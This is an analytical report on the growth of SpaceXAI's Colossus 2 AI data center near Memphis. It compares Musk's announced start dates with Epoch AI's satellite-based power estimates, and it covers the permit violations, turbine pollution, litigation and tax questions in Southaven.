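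Macrohard's first cluster is a good example of the calculation. On 8 September 2025, a satellite image showed 121 air-cooled chillers at the site. These are refrigeration machines with fans on top, which cool the water for the racks and blow the heat into the air. To judge how much heat one chiller can remove, Epoch AI counts its fans and compares it with the specifications of commercial products. It then applies a formula:

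IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI concluded that the 121 chillers could support about 200 megawatts. If the other heat adds 10%, for example, each chiller has to remove about 1.82 megawatts (1.82 × 121 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 200).

In the September image, several gas turbines were in place in Southaven but not fully connected. By 19 October they looked connected and the battery facility looked complete, so Epoch AI chose that date for the start of the first cluster. Musk's posts supported the timing. SpaceX's prospectus gave the number of chips in the cluster, and Epoch AI used it to calculate 239 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI chose this figure over the 200 megawatts estimated from the chillers because it considers a known number of chips a better guide than cooling equipment.

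SemiAnalysis had counted 119 chillers about two weeks before the September image, so the count is probably reliable. The missing 39 megawatts may come from an error in the estimated capacity of each chiller, or from chillers that arrived after the image.

Epoch AI made the same comparison for June 2026. The prospectus implied 946 megawatts for the first 440,000 chips, while the visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts and the turbines about 900. Those estimates are close enough to back up the 946-megawatt figure, but it still comes from SpaceX, and Epoch AI used the images mainly to decide when the company had reached it. SpaceX published the prospectus months before Musk announced Gun Range and Spam, so Epoch AI has no similar starting point for the new buildings.

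The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also recommends checking permits and company statements against satellite images. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so this isn't an independent endorsement.

### The November update

Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 from 946 megawatts to 1,246 between 27 and 30 November. According to a summary on the news site Digg, the new estimate counts Macrohard, Macroharder and Minihard as operational. The summary also includes Epoch AI's projections for Gun Range and Spam.

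| Date | Stage | IT power | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | First 110,000 chips | 239 MW | |
| 6 April 2026 | Second 110,000 chips | 490 MW | 251 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | Next 220,000 chips | 946 MW | 456 MW |
| Late November 2026 | All three earlier buildings operational | 1,246 MW | 300 MW |
| Early February 2027 (projected) | Gun Range | 1,511 MW | 265 MW |
| Early March 2027 (projected) | Spam | 1,776 MW | 265 MW |

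Even at the lower November figure, Colossus 2 was the largest AI data center in the database by computing speed. The update also put it first by power, ahead of Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Ben Cottier expected no other site to have meaningfully more computing capacity until the second half of 2027.

A doubling would take Colossus 2 to about 2.5 gigawatts, according to TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*. To do that in 30 days, SpaceXAI would have to add about 42 megawatts a day. Epoch AI's forecast implies about six megawatts a day until early March, which is close to the fastest pace Colossus 2 has reached, between April and June 2026.

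These daily rates are rough because Epoch AI raises its estimates in steps as new evidence comes in. According to its *AI data centers updates*, the estimate for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, went from 421 to 824 megawatts within five days around the end of October, partly because of a correction. Still, Musk's schedule requires about six times the pace of April to June.

Musk and Epoch AI also seem to disagree about how many chips were already running. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.475 million H100-equivalents corresponds to about 584,000 chips. That is only 34,000 more than Musk said were running in late September, apparently before Minihard had started, and well short of the 770,000 SpaceXAI plans for the three buildings. If Musk's September count and Epoch AI's November estimate are both right, Minihard was still mostly empty when Epoch AI classed it as operational.

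The projections for the new buildings are low in the same way. By Epoch AI's ratios, 265 megawatts is enough for roughly 120,000 GB300s, but Musk plans 220,000 at Gun Range and about 200,000 at Spam. A different assumption about power per chip can't explain the gap, because dividing 265 megawatts among 220,000 chips would leave 1.2 kilowatts for each, less than the GPU alone needs.

Epoch AI must therefore expect fewer chips than Musk does, at least when the buildings open. It also gives both buildings the same increase, even though Musk plans about 20,000 fewer chips for Spam, which looks more like a standard assumption about a first phase than a separate measurement of each building. If so, the forecast is consistent with SpaceXAI reaching Musk's chip counts later in 2027, but not with a doubling by early January.

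### How the forecast could be wrong

The February date for Gun Range is already generous to SpaceXAI. For a new building, Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and the start of operation, to cover interior work, racks and networking, and longer if there is no sign of cooling or power. By that rule, starting in early February would require a finished roof in early September, when Southaven had only just approved the design, so Epoch AI must have assumed that SpaceXAI would work faster than usual. If the roof was finished in early November, the rule would give a start in early April. The rule can't be used for Spam because the warehouse already had a roof.

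A looser definition of "operational" wouldn't explain much of the gap between the two schedules either. Some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, and others when a cluster comes online. Epoch AI looks for the first indication of live electrical load or operation, so a partial opening in December could count under its definition too.

Epoch AI's dates can be too early, because equipment is often visible before the chips are in use. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI found about 350 megawatts of cooling at Colossus 2 in January 2026. Epoch AI now estimates that the site had only 239 megawatts of working IT capacity at the time. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a similar problem in Abilene. In April 2026, a post by Oracle, which runs the site, implied that only 200 megawatts were operational. Epoch AI then moved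 its date for 600 megawatts from 1 April to late May, and its date for two further buildings from July to November.

Old images can have the opposite effect and make Epoch AI slow to notice progress. Sentinel-2 photographs the site about every three days, but clouds can hide it, and the images are too coarse to count fans. Detailed images are much less frequent. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the dated entries for Colossus 2 are 70 to 86 days apart. When Epoch AI updated its page on 12 August, the latest image was seven weeks old. If Gun Range and Spam opened in December, Epoch AI might not be able to confirm it until February without drone images or a company statement.

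Temporary cooling is another reason the estimates could be too low. SpaceXAI can bring in and move mobile coolers between satellite images, and from above they are easy to confuse with other equipment. Epoch AI's own August forecast of 1,531 megawatts for the first three buildings relied on mobile coolers for about 141 megawatts, because the permanent cooling it expected could support only about 1,390. Cold weather could also let SpaceXAI run more chips on the same permanent coolers for a few months.

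The chip types at Colossus 2 are less uncertain than at many other sites because SpaceX has named the models and said how many of each it has. Elsewhere, Epoch AI often has to infer the type from its estimates of which chips each company owns. When it changed the assumed mix of chips at Huawei's Wuhu site in China on 6 November, its estimate of the site's computing speed fell by 45%, while its power estimate fell by only 1%.

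Epoch AI simplifies its estimate by adding the same 14% for networking and other equipment to the server power of every type of chip. Gun Range has a larger network than Spam and will probably need a higher percentage, but the difference is likely to be small compared with the gap between Musk's numbers and Epoch AI's.

The cooling model has larger errors. A cooling unit's real capacity could be twice the estimate or half of it, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, the model has done better. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, within 1% of the figure in a permit. But that building uses cooling towers, while Colossus 2 uses chillers and large arrays of dry coolers. Mistaking one type of equipment for another can make an estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook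 air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

When Epoch AI could compare the model's results only with a less certain figure, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This test is lenient because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. More generally, Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

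That factor gives a range of 890 to about 1,740 megawatts around the 1,246 at Colossus 2. The three earlier buildings would need roughly the top of that range to run all 770,000 planned chips, so Epoch AI's estimate doesn't rule out that they were full. For Gun Range, the same factor would raise 265 megawatts to only about 370, well below the 500 or so that 220,000 chips would need.

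## The case against building this way in Southaven

Most objections in Southaven concern the shortcuts that let SpaceXAI build quickly. The company ran gas turbines without air permits, and state regulators allege that it began construction without water permits. Residents near the power plant complain about its noise and exhaust. Critics also say the company tells the public too little and creates few jobs. Several of these disputes have become legal cases, but only the one over air permits could soon cut off electricity to Gun Range and Spam.

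### Noise and exhaust

Taylor Logsdon, who bought a house about 11 years ago in Colonial Hills, a neighborhood next to the power plant, told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children up at night. In March the acoustics firm Roland, Woolworth & Associates reported that the plant's low-frequency noise could be four to 16 times as loud as the background in a quiet suburb, depending on the distance. That is roughly 20 to 40 decibels above the background. The plant has a $7 million sound wall, but Gaffney found that it did little. Low-frequency sound waves are several meters long, so they bend easily over a wall.

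Logsdon and other residents have filed a class action over lost sleep and falling property values. SpaceXAI has offered to buy nearby homes from owners who give up their noise claims, so each sale could shrink the lawsuit. Logsdon, whose mortgage costs about $500 a month, doesn't think her family could afford to move.

SpaceXAI did not respond to Gaffney's requests for comment. It has promised the city a quieter, permanent building for the turbines, and aldermen William Jerome and George Payne say they will hold it to that. Asked whether he believed the company, Payne said, "I hope so." The class action could cost SpaceXAI money or force it to make the plant quieter, but probably not before the two buildings are due to open.

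Residents find the exhaust harder to judge than the noise. Logsdon set up three air monitors, which over four months recorded fine particles above the federal daily health standard about a third of the time. The monitors can't measure how much of this pollution came from the turbines, and the area already had dirty air. The American Lung Association gave DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, an F for its number of high-ozone days.

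According to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), the plant can emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with over 400 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, represents the NAACP, the civil rights organization suing over the turbines. These figures are for potential emissions, which regulators use to decide whether a plant needs a permit. Actual emissions may be lower.

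### Construction before water permits

Rain can wash soil and chemicals from a construction site into streams and drinking water, so Mississippi requires builders to get a stormwater permit before they start. SpaceXAI's affiliate MZX Tech applied for permits in Southaven in 2026, but at a meeting in July, officials from the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) learned that MZX Tech had already begun work on about 30 acres. Inspectors visited on 16 July, and the agency sent two notices of violation on 10 August, according to *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (Rozier, 2026).

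One notice covers a former Southaven training facility beside Horn Lake Creek, which matches Gun Range. Inspectors found that the storm drains there were unprotected and dust control was inadequate. The other notice covers 2400 Stateline Road, the address of Macroharder. Construction there seemed to have started around the beginning of 2026, although the property's last stormwater permit had expired in 2023.

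SpaceX told investors about possible penalties at three sites, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceX facing $6.1 million in penalties for potential environmental violations*. Neither outlet names Spam. The third site could be Spam or the power plant, which is also part of the area where MZX Tech applied for construction permits. The power plant is somewhat more likely because converting a warehouse usually involves less digging than building on open land.

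MDEQ warned that both violations would carry the maximum penalty of $25,000 for each day work continued without a permit. SpaceX put its total exposure at up to $6.1 million in a securities filing on 22 October. That equals 244 days of violations at the maximum rate, for example about 81 days at each of three sites. Macroharder alone would account for $4.9 million if work there ran from 1 January until the inspection. MDEQ declined to tell Rozier whether the $6.1 million was accurate.

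In the same filing, SpaceX said it was cooperating and wanted to settle everything in "a single agreed order", a settlement between a company and its regulator that usually includes a fine and a list of repairs. MDEQ threatened fines for continued work, but there is no report that it ordered the company to stop, so this case will probably cost SpaceX only money.

The fine won't cost SpaceXAI much. At the rate Anthropic pays for its leased chips, a full Gun Range would produce about $28 million of computing a day, more than a thousand times the daily fine. Gun Range and Spam together would produce more than the entire $6.1 million in under three hours. Even a company that expected the maximum fine would profit from starting without a permit if doing so saved a single day.

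The inspection also gives some support to Musk's schedule, because work at Gun Range had begun by mid-July, nearly seven weeks before Southaven's aldermen approved the building's design. SpaceXAI could have prepared the ground during that time and started on the structure soon after the vote. MDEQ had sent its notice about the site three weeks before the vote.

### Secrecy and promises

A few days before SpaceXAI's project in Southaven became public, Jerome signed a nondisclosure agreement that barred him from discussing the plans until the company announced them. He told Gaffney that the city had nothing to hide, but advised other communities to keep data centers away from homes and to check their laws before inviting companies in.

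The turbines arrived with little notice too. By July state regulators had counted more than twice as many as the company acknowledged in January. MDEQ said in May that the company didn't have to report new "temporary-mobile" units, according to Our Tupelo's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. When asked whether there was any limit on their number, the agency said it was "evaluating the situation."

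Krystal Polk owns a family home facing the plant. Years earlier, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, sent people to her family's door several times before it built a gas plant nearby. Polk told Gaffney that xAI never came. Instead, she said, its representatives have repeatedly stopped her relatives near the house to ask what they were doing there. She and her children now carry tax records to prove the property is theirs.

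SpaceXAI promised to build a plant in Memphis to supply recycled water, but the city never got a binding agreement, and construction stopped with the plant partly finished. Doug McGowen, who runs the city's utility, said he learned of the pause "at the same time as everyone else." SpaceXAI's president told him that work could resume in early 2027. According to a local water group, finishing the plant would cost another $100 million, which is less than three days of Anthropic's payments. SpaceXAI could easily afford that, so the delay is a reason for Southaven to get the promise of quieter turbines in writing.

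### Taxes and jobs

Data centers cost a great deal to build but employ few people once open. The state values SpaceXAI's expansion in Southaven at more than $20 billion, and Mayor Darren Musselwhite said in January that it could bring more than 100 jobs. That is roughly one job for every $200 million. These figures date from the announcement of Macroharder, long before SpaceXAI announced Gun Range and Spam. They also leave out construction jobs, which are far more numerous but temporary.

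Musselwhite also expected about $60 million in additional revenue for the city, the county and the schools. Gaffney puts the city's share in 2028 at more than $20 billion, but evidently means $20 million, which would be nearly a quarter of Southaven's main operating budget. SpaceXAI is also paying $40 million for new police and fire facilities under the land swap. Payne said it was hard for any community "to just say no and turn it down."

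Critics of the deal can point to the taxes SpaceXAI doesn't pay. Mississippi exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on computing equipment and from state corporate income tax. Without the exemption, the state's 7% sales tax would bring in $70 million on every $1 billion of chips, more than the $60 million Musselwhite expected.

The usual defense of such exemptions, that the company would otherwise build elsewhere and the state would get nothing, is plausible for a company's first site but less convincing for Gun Range. xAI reportedly considered eight locations before it chose Memphis. By 2026, however, SpaceXAI had a power plant across the road from Gun Range, and the high price it paid for the land suggests that Southaven had some bargaining power. Memphis didn't need to give the company a property tax break. According to the city's mayor, xAI never asked for one, and the city now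 reserves 25% of the property taxes from the company's facilities, up to $100 million, for public projects nearby.

### Do "temporary" turbines need permits?

The Clean Air Act requires the owner of a large new source of pollution to get a permit before construction and, generally, to install the best available pollution controls. In its complaint, published by Earthjustice, the NAACP argues that xAI and MZX Tech avoided this requirement for their first 27 turbines by never applying for a permit.

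When the turbines arrived in 2025, MDEQ told the company that it didn't need permits for them because they were "temporary" and "mobile". They stand on trailers, and the state allowed each to run for up to 12 months. MDEQ relied on a federal exemption for portable "nonroad engines", such as a diesel generator that a contractor moves between jobs.

The NAACP's lawyers say the exemption doesn't cover turbines. Patrick Anderson of the Southern Environmental Law Center told Rozier that turbines need air permits "whatever you want to call them." The wording of the Clean Air Act supports this view, because its definition of a nonroad engine excludes engines already subject to federal standards for stationary sources, and large gas turbines have had such standards for decades. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that temporary turbines with emissions above federal thresholds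 may need permits, according to Gaffney.

Whether the turbines need a federal operating permit may also depend on whether regulators count them separately or as one plant. In May the NAACP estimated that 33 of them could emit 2,508 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, an average of 76 tons each. That average is below 100 tons, the general federal threshold for a major source that needs an operating permit, but the total is about 25 times the threshold. The NAACP argues that the turbines work as one power plant and that regulators should treat them as one.

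MDEQ maintains that the turbines comply with state rules. Jerome defended the company on the same basis: "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they're not illegal."

Chief U.S. District Judge Debra Brown rejected the state's interpretation on 30 October, when she refused to dismiss the NAACP's suit. She ruled that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She also rejected xAI's arguments that the NAACP had no right to sue and that such suits are unconstitutional. Her ruling removes xAI's main defense unless a higher court reverses it, but she hasn't found that xAI broke the law.

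MDEQ responded that it took the opinion seriously but was not a party to the case, so the ruling did not bind it. An agency spokesperson told Rozier that MDEQ would make sure its policies complied with the law once the litigation ended. In the meantime, SpaceXAI can keep running the turbines unless Brown orders it to stop.

### The federal government takes SpaceXAI's side

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters if they first notify the company, the state and the EPA. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) and Bot Mutiny give dates for the main steps in the NAACP's case.

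| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 February | The NAACP gives notice that it intends to sue |
| 14 April | It files the suit |
| 6 May | It asks for a preliminary injunction |
| 15 June | The Justice Department asks to join the case and end it |
| 18 September | The department appeals before Brown has issued a written ruling |
| 19 October | Brown lets the government join but refuses to end the case |
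| 23 October | The department files its own claim against the NAACP |
| 30 October | Brown refuses xAI's request to dismiss the suit |

The Justice Department argued that the lawsuit endangered national security because Colossus 2 supports Grok, which the military uses. In a declaration submitted by the department, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security" and said it had helped U.S. forces attack 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* reports that he also said Grok was one of only four AI models that support critical operations on the military's secret and top-secret networks.

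Laura Thoms of Earthjustice called the intervention a "desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies" in ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*.

The declaration is good evidence that the military uses Grok, but weaker evidence that the military needs all of Colossus 2. SpaceX leases a large share of its chips to Anthropic and other customers. If it lost some of its electricity, it could cut commercial work first and keep enough chips running for the military. Stanley also warned about losing reserve computing capacity, but that is a stronger argument for keeping spare chips available than for running every turbine.

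The government's legal argument, which didn't depend on Grok, was that only the executive branch can enforce federal law, so the government must be able to end a private suit it opposes. Brown replied that Congress wanted private citizens to be able to sue when officials decline "for whatever reason" to enforce the act (Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). Officials can block such a suit by starting and seriously pursuing their own case against the polluter, but the EPA had not brought one against xAI or MZX Tech.

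In its October claim, the Justice Department asked Brown to declare that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States." She had rejected almost the same argument four days earlier, so the government's better chance is probably on appeal. Before her October ruling, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court above hers, had declined to pause the case because she had not yet decided anything the government could appeal.

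### The deadline for removing the turbines

On 30 July, just before the first turbines reached their 12-month limit, a Mississippi commission and MZX Tech signed an agreed order. It allows 13 turbines to run until the end of 2026 because the permanent power plant is late, and sets a rolling timetable for the others. Benzinga's *SpaceXAI Agrees To Pull Temporary Turbines Near Memphis* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI said it could begin removing turbines in August 2026 and that all of them would be gone by July 2027.

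The order gives the state a firm final date, but it weakens the argument that the turbines are temporary. The 13 turbines with extensions will run for more than 12 months, so they no longer qualify for the exemption even under the state's original reading.

The order also creates a deadline in December 2026, the month Spam is due to open. The company installed its first 27 turbines between August and December 2025, and by the end of December 2026 all of them will have reached either their 12-month limit or the end of their extension. The 42 turbines it added in 2026 can stay longer. MDEQ extended the first deadline when the permanent plant was late and might do so again, but Brown's ruling makes another extension harder to defend.

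SpaceXAI plans to replace the temporary fleet with 41 permanent turbines, which have an air permit. More than 300 people attended the state's public hearing on that permit, and every speaker opposed it. Jaricus Whitlock, an air permit manager at MDEQ, said computer modeling showed the emissions would stay within federal and state standards. Regulators must approve projects that meet those standards even if residents object, according to Mississippi Public Broadcasting's *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*.

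Opponents challenged the permit, but the permit board upheld it after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026). The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* said the agency had "ruled in favor of itself". Opponents can still appeal to a state court. If they won, SpaceXAI could struggle to power the two buildings after July 2027, but an appeal is unlikely to affect when the buildings open.

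### Fines or a shutdown

The NAACP wants the court to impose civil penalties of up to $124,426 per day for each violation, according to Moltzen. If Brown treated the whole plant as one continuing violation from 1 August 2025 to 6 December 2026, the maximum would be about $61 million. Counting the first 27 turbines separately would raise it to more than $1 billion. Judges can set much lower penalties, and the money would go to the U.S. Treasury, not to residents of Southaven. Even $1 billion would be less than the value of one month's computing in Gun Range and Spam at Anthropic's rate.

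The greater threat to the schedule is the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would apply while the case continues. The NAACP wants SpaceXAI to stop the turbines until it has permits and pollution controls. If Brown granted this, the buildings already running would lose much of their electricity, and SpaceXAI would have little left for new ones. She could instead limit the number of turbines or set a deadline for installing controls. As of 24 October she had not ruled.

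To decide, Brown has to consider whether the NAACP is likely to win, whether its members face harm that money can't repair, how that harm compares with the harm to SpaceXAI, and what is in the public interest. Her ruling on "mobile sources" helps the NAACP with the first question, and the alleged health effects help with the second because payment can't reverse harm such as an asthma attack.

The last two are harder for the NAACP. Brown called national security irrelevant when she refused to let the government end the suit, but she can't ignore it when weighing the public interest. To protect whales, environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar, but the Supreme Court overturned them in 2008 because it gave more weight to military training. SpaceXAI's case is weaker than the Navy's because it is a private company with commercial customers. Governor Tate Reeves has warned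 that a shutdown would cause "immediate and substantial disruption" to Mississippi's economy.

A partial injunction therefore seems more likely than a complete shutdown. It could still delay Gun Range and Spam, because SpaceXAI would probably use its remaining electricity for chips that already have customers. The company could ask the Fifth Circuit to suspend the injunction during an appeal, and this time the court would have a ruling to review.

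## Whose dates have held so far

Musk and Epoch AI could both turn out to be right about Gun Range, because "operational" can refer to stages that can be months apart. It can mean that the shell is finished, the first racks have power, all the chips are in place, or the building can run all of them at full load for weeks.

In mid-January 2026, Macrohard was running about 110,000 chips, a third of the 330,000 planned. SpaceXAI had bought the building ready-made, and racks had been inside since July 2025. The cooling equipment could support about 350 megawatts, enough for at most 160,000 chips, so Macrohard couldn't have run at full load even with all its racks installed.

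Gun Range could open the same way. In September the Russian technology site iXBT reported that SpaceXAI can add chips to Colossus 2 in blocks of 110,000, and that the main constraint is optical links and network equipment. Gun Range would hold two such blocks. If SpaceXAI switched on only one by New Year, Musk could fairly call the building operational with only half its chips running.

One block of GB300s needs about 250 megawatts of IT power, close to the 265 megawatts that Epoch AI expects each new building to add. Epoch AI's forecast is therefore consistent with one block each in Gun Range and Spam.

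A building's cooling equipment can be finished weeks before its chips are running. By 22 August 2025, SemiAnalysis could count enough chillers at Macrohard for about 110,000 chips, but Epoch AI dates the start of that cluster to 19 October, eight weeks later. Epoch AI's power figures describe how much power a site can already draw, so only metered electricity data could show whether a building sustains its full load.

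### Forecasts and outcomes

The table compares earlier forecasts with the best available dates. Its gigawatt figures are total site power, which is 1.4 times Epoch AI's estimate of IT power.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Musk | Colossus 1 doubles to 200,000 chips "in a few months" | Between December 2024 and 17 February 2025 |
| July 2025 | Musk | First chips at Colossus 2 start in "a few weeks" | 19 October 2025 |
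| November 2025 | Epoch AI | Colossus 2 passes 1 GW in February 2026 | Between 6 April and 15 June 2026 |
| January 2026 | xAI | Macroharder starts in February | Probably between 6 April and 15 June |
| 17 January 2026 | Musk | Colossus 2 is already a 1 GW cluster | About 0.3 GW at the time |
| 17 January 2026 | Musk | 1.5 GW in April | Between 15 June and late November |
| 19 January 2026 | Epoch AI | 1 GW in May | Between 6 April and 15 June |
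| 2026 prospectus | SpaceX | At least 220,000 more GB300s | In place by 15 June |
| August 2026 | Epoch AI | Minihard complete on 25 February 2027 | Operational by late November 2026 |
| 24 September 2026 | Musk | 220,000 more chips the following week | Not confirmed |
| 31 October 2026 | Musk | Gun Range running by the end of November | No report of a start by 6 December |

Most of these outcomes are Epoch AI's own estimates, so it is partly checking its own work. SpaceX's numbers provide some check on those estimates. The prospectus gives the size of the first clusters, and Musk's later chip counts fit the slower timeline better than the one he announced in January.

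Musk's September 2024 promise to double Colossus 1 from 100,000 chips to 200,000 held up well. Data Center Frontier reports that the company got there in 92 days, while Epoch AI dates the full 200,000 to 17 February 2025, when xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. Even the later date is within six months of his promise. The two dates may mark different milestones, since a company can install chips well before it uses them together.

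Musk's first date for Colossus 2 was less accurate. In a post quoted in TweakTown's *Elon Musk*, he said that "the first batch of 550k GB200s & GB300s" would start going online in a few weeks. The 550,000 could be the size of the first batch or of the whole order. The first 110,000 took about three months, and Musk did not report all 550,000 running until September 2026, 14 months after the post.

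### The gigawatt announced in January

On 17 January 2026, Musk called Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and said it would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April. Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online* reported as fact that the site had reached 1 gigawatt. Two days later, according to 3DTested, Epoch AI replied that the site probably wouldn't reach 1 gigawatt until May and didn't have enough cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter.

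Musk's gigawatt figure fits the finished cluster, whose 550,000 chips need about 1,090 megawatts of server power at SpaceX's own ratios. But by Epoch AI's dating of the clusters in the prospectus, only 110,000 chips, a fifth of the total, were running when he announced it. Musk himself counted 550,000 on 24 September, and by that standard he had announced the gigawatt up to eight months early.

The dates look more accurate when judged by total site power. Epoch AI's estimates come to about 690 megawatts on 6 April and 1,320 on 15 June, so the site passed one gigawatt between those dates. By this measure, Musk's date was three to five months too early, and Epoch AI's forecast of May falls in the middle of the period.

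xAI made a similar claim about computing speed. According to Teslarati, it said that Colossus 1 and 2 together already represented more than a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures for January add up to 554,000 and pass a million only between April and June. xAI may have used a more generous conversion, but the delay is about the same as for the gigawatt, which suggests that the company was again counting chips it had not yet switched on.

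Colossus 2 also missed its promised 1.5 gigawatts in April. At the end of June, SpaceX reported 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity for the whole company, including Colossus 1, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. That figure may leave out cooling, so it isn't directly comparable, but Epoch AI's mid-June estimate for Colossus 2 was below 1.5 gigawatts even with cooling included. If Musk's September chip count is right, the site had passed 1.5 gigawatts by then, at most five months late.

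SpaceX's prospectus has a better record on dates than Musk's posts. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX completed the prospectus's "next phase", at least 220,000 more GB300s, on time. That is only one case, but a company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so its lawyers have a reason to remove optimistic dates.

### When Macroharder and Minihard started

Macroharder is the closest precedent for Spam, because SpaceXAI converted a warehouse in Southaven for each. When the state announced Macroharder in January, xAI planned to begin operations there in February, according to Area Development's *xAI Plans Southaven, Mississippi, Data Center Operations* (2026). No public source gives the date operations began.

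Satellite evidence suggests that Macroharder probably began running chips between 6 April and 15 June. On 6 April, crews were only starting to build the dry coolers for what Epoch AI calls Building 2, evidently Macroharder. Epoch AI counted 220,000 working chips at Colossus 2 on that date, and Macrohard had room for all of them. By 15 June the count was 440,000, which is 110,000 more than Macrohard is supposed to hold. Minihard's roof was only half finished, so the extra chips were most likely in Macroharder.

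That would put Macroharder's start five to 15 weeks after the end of February. SpaceXAI could have run a few racks there earlier with mobile coolers, and xAI might have counted that as the start of operations. By Musk's count, the building was full in late September, seven months after the planned opening.

Minihard was ready sooner than Epoch AI expected. ServerNews reports that the company applied in March for a permit for a $659 million building on a neighboring plot, and confirmed in July that this was Minihard. In August, Epoch AI forecast completion on 25 February 2027, but in late November it classed the building as operational, three months ahead of that date.

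The forecast was wrong about size as well as the date. In August, Epoch AI expected the three earlier buildings to reach 1,531 megawatts of IT power once Minihard was complete. Its November figure for them is 1,246 megawatts, and it now projects growth only from Gun Range and Spam. It therefore moved the date forward and cut the expected total by 285 megawatts. If SpaceXAI later fills Minihard to the planned 220,000 chips, the August forecast may prove closer on size than the November one.

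Musk gave a date of around 1 October for another 220,000 chips to start running. He didn't name the building, but iXBT linked the chips to Minihard. There is no independent evidence that they have started. Epoch AI's November figure doesn't show whether they have, because it is only about enough for the chips already running in September.

xAI once planned to have a million GPUs in Memphis by 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In September Musk counted 230,000 at Colossus 1 and 550,000 at Colossus 2. A full Minihard would bring the total to exactly one million, so whether the company has met the target depends on whether that building is full.

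### How far to trust each forecaster

Musk's start dates have been somewhat optimistic. The first chips at Colossus 2 came about two months later than "a few weeks" would suggest, and Macroharder's came one to three and a half months late. A similar delay of two months would put Gun Range's start at the end of January and Spam's at the end of February. Epoch AI's forecasts are close to these adjusted dates, at early February for Gun Range and early March for Spam.

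His announcements of full capacity deserve more doubt. In January he called a cluster a gigawatt when only a fifth of its chips were running, and the rest took months to arrive. If he posts that Gun Range is operational, some racks have probably started, but the post would be poor evidence that all 3,056 have.

Epoch AI's dates have been both too early and too late. In a November 2025 article, it expected Colossus 2 to pass one gigawatt in February 2026, which was at least five weeks too early. It moved the date to May after seeing how little cooling was in place. Its date for Minihard was too late. Its forecast of total computing speed was more accurate. In the same article, it expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and a year later it estimated 1.475 million, about 5% more.

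Epoch AI can also be slow to record what has already happened. On 6 November 2026 it still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, based on the state of the site in June, although Musk had counted 110,000 more chips six weeks earlier. If Epoch AI hasn't reported a building as running in a given week, that is therefore weak evidence that it is idle.

Epoch AI's forecast for Minihard was three months too late, which is the best reason to think its date for Gun Range could be too late as well. Minihard and Gun Range are both new buildings, and SpaceXAI put up Minihard in about five months. The same error for Gun Range would mean it opened in early November, which no evidence supports. An error half that size would put the opening in the second half of December.

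### Gun Range and Spam in early December

Gun Range's end-of-November deadline passed without any announcement that it was running. Southaven's aldermen had approved the building's design only 90 days earlier. On 5 November, The Daily Memphian's *Musk confirms two additional sites near Macrohard data center* described both sites as under development, and by 6 December no public report had described either as operating.

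Epoch AI's late-November update, which put both new buildings in 2027, supports the same conclusion. Epoch recorded earlier growth late, so a few racks could still be running at Gun Range. But the update makes a full building by the deadline very unlikely, because 220,000 chips would need about 500 megawatts of cooling, and that much equipment is hard to overlook.

The news site Digg has been circulating a remark in which Musk expects another 220,000 chips in late December "if we get lucky". The remark comes from his September post and is not a new forecast. 钛媒体 dates the post to Thursday, 24 September. 华尔街见闻 gives 25 September, but iXBT had already published its report by late evening on the 24th, Memphis time.

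In that post, Musk attached the condition about luck only to the December batch, which Spam later replaced. He did not repeat the condition when he announced the two buildings five weeks later. Nothing public from those five weeks shows whether he had grown more confident or simply left it out, so the September wording is probably the better guide to how firm the December date was.

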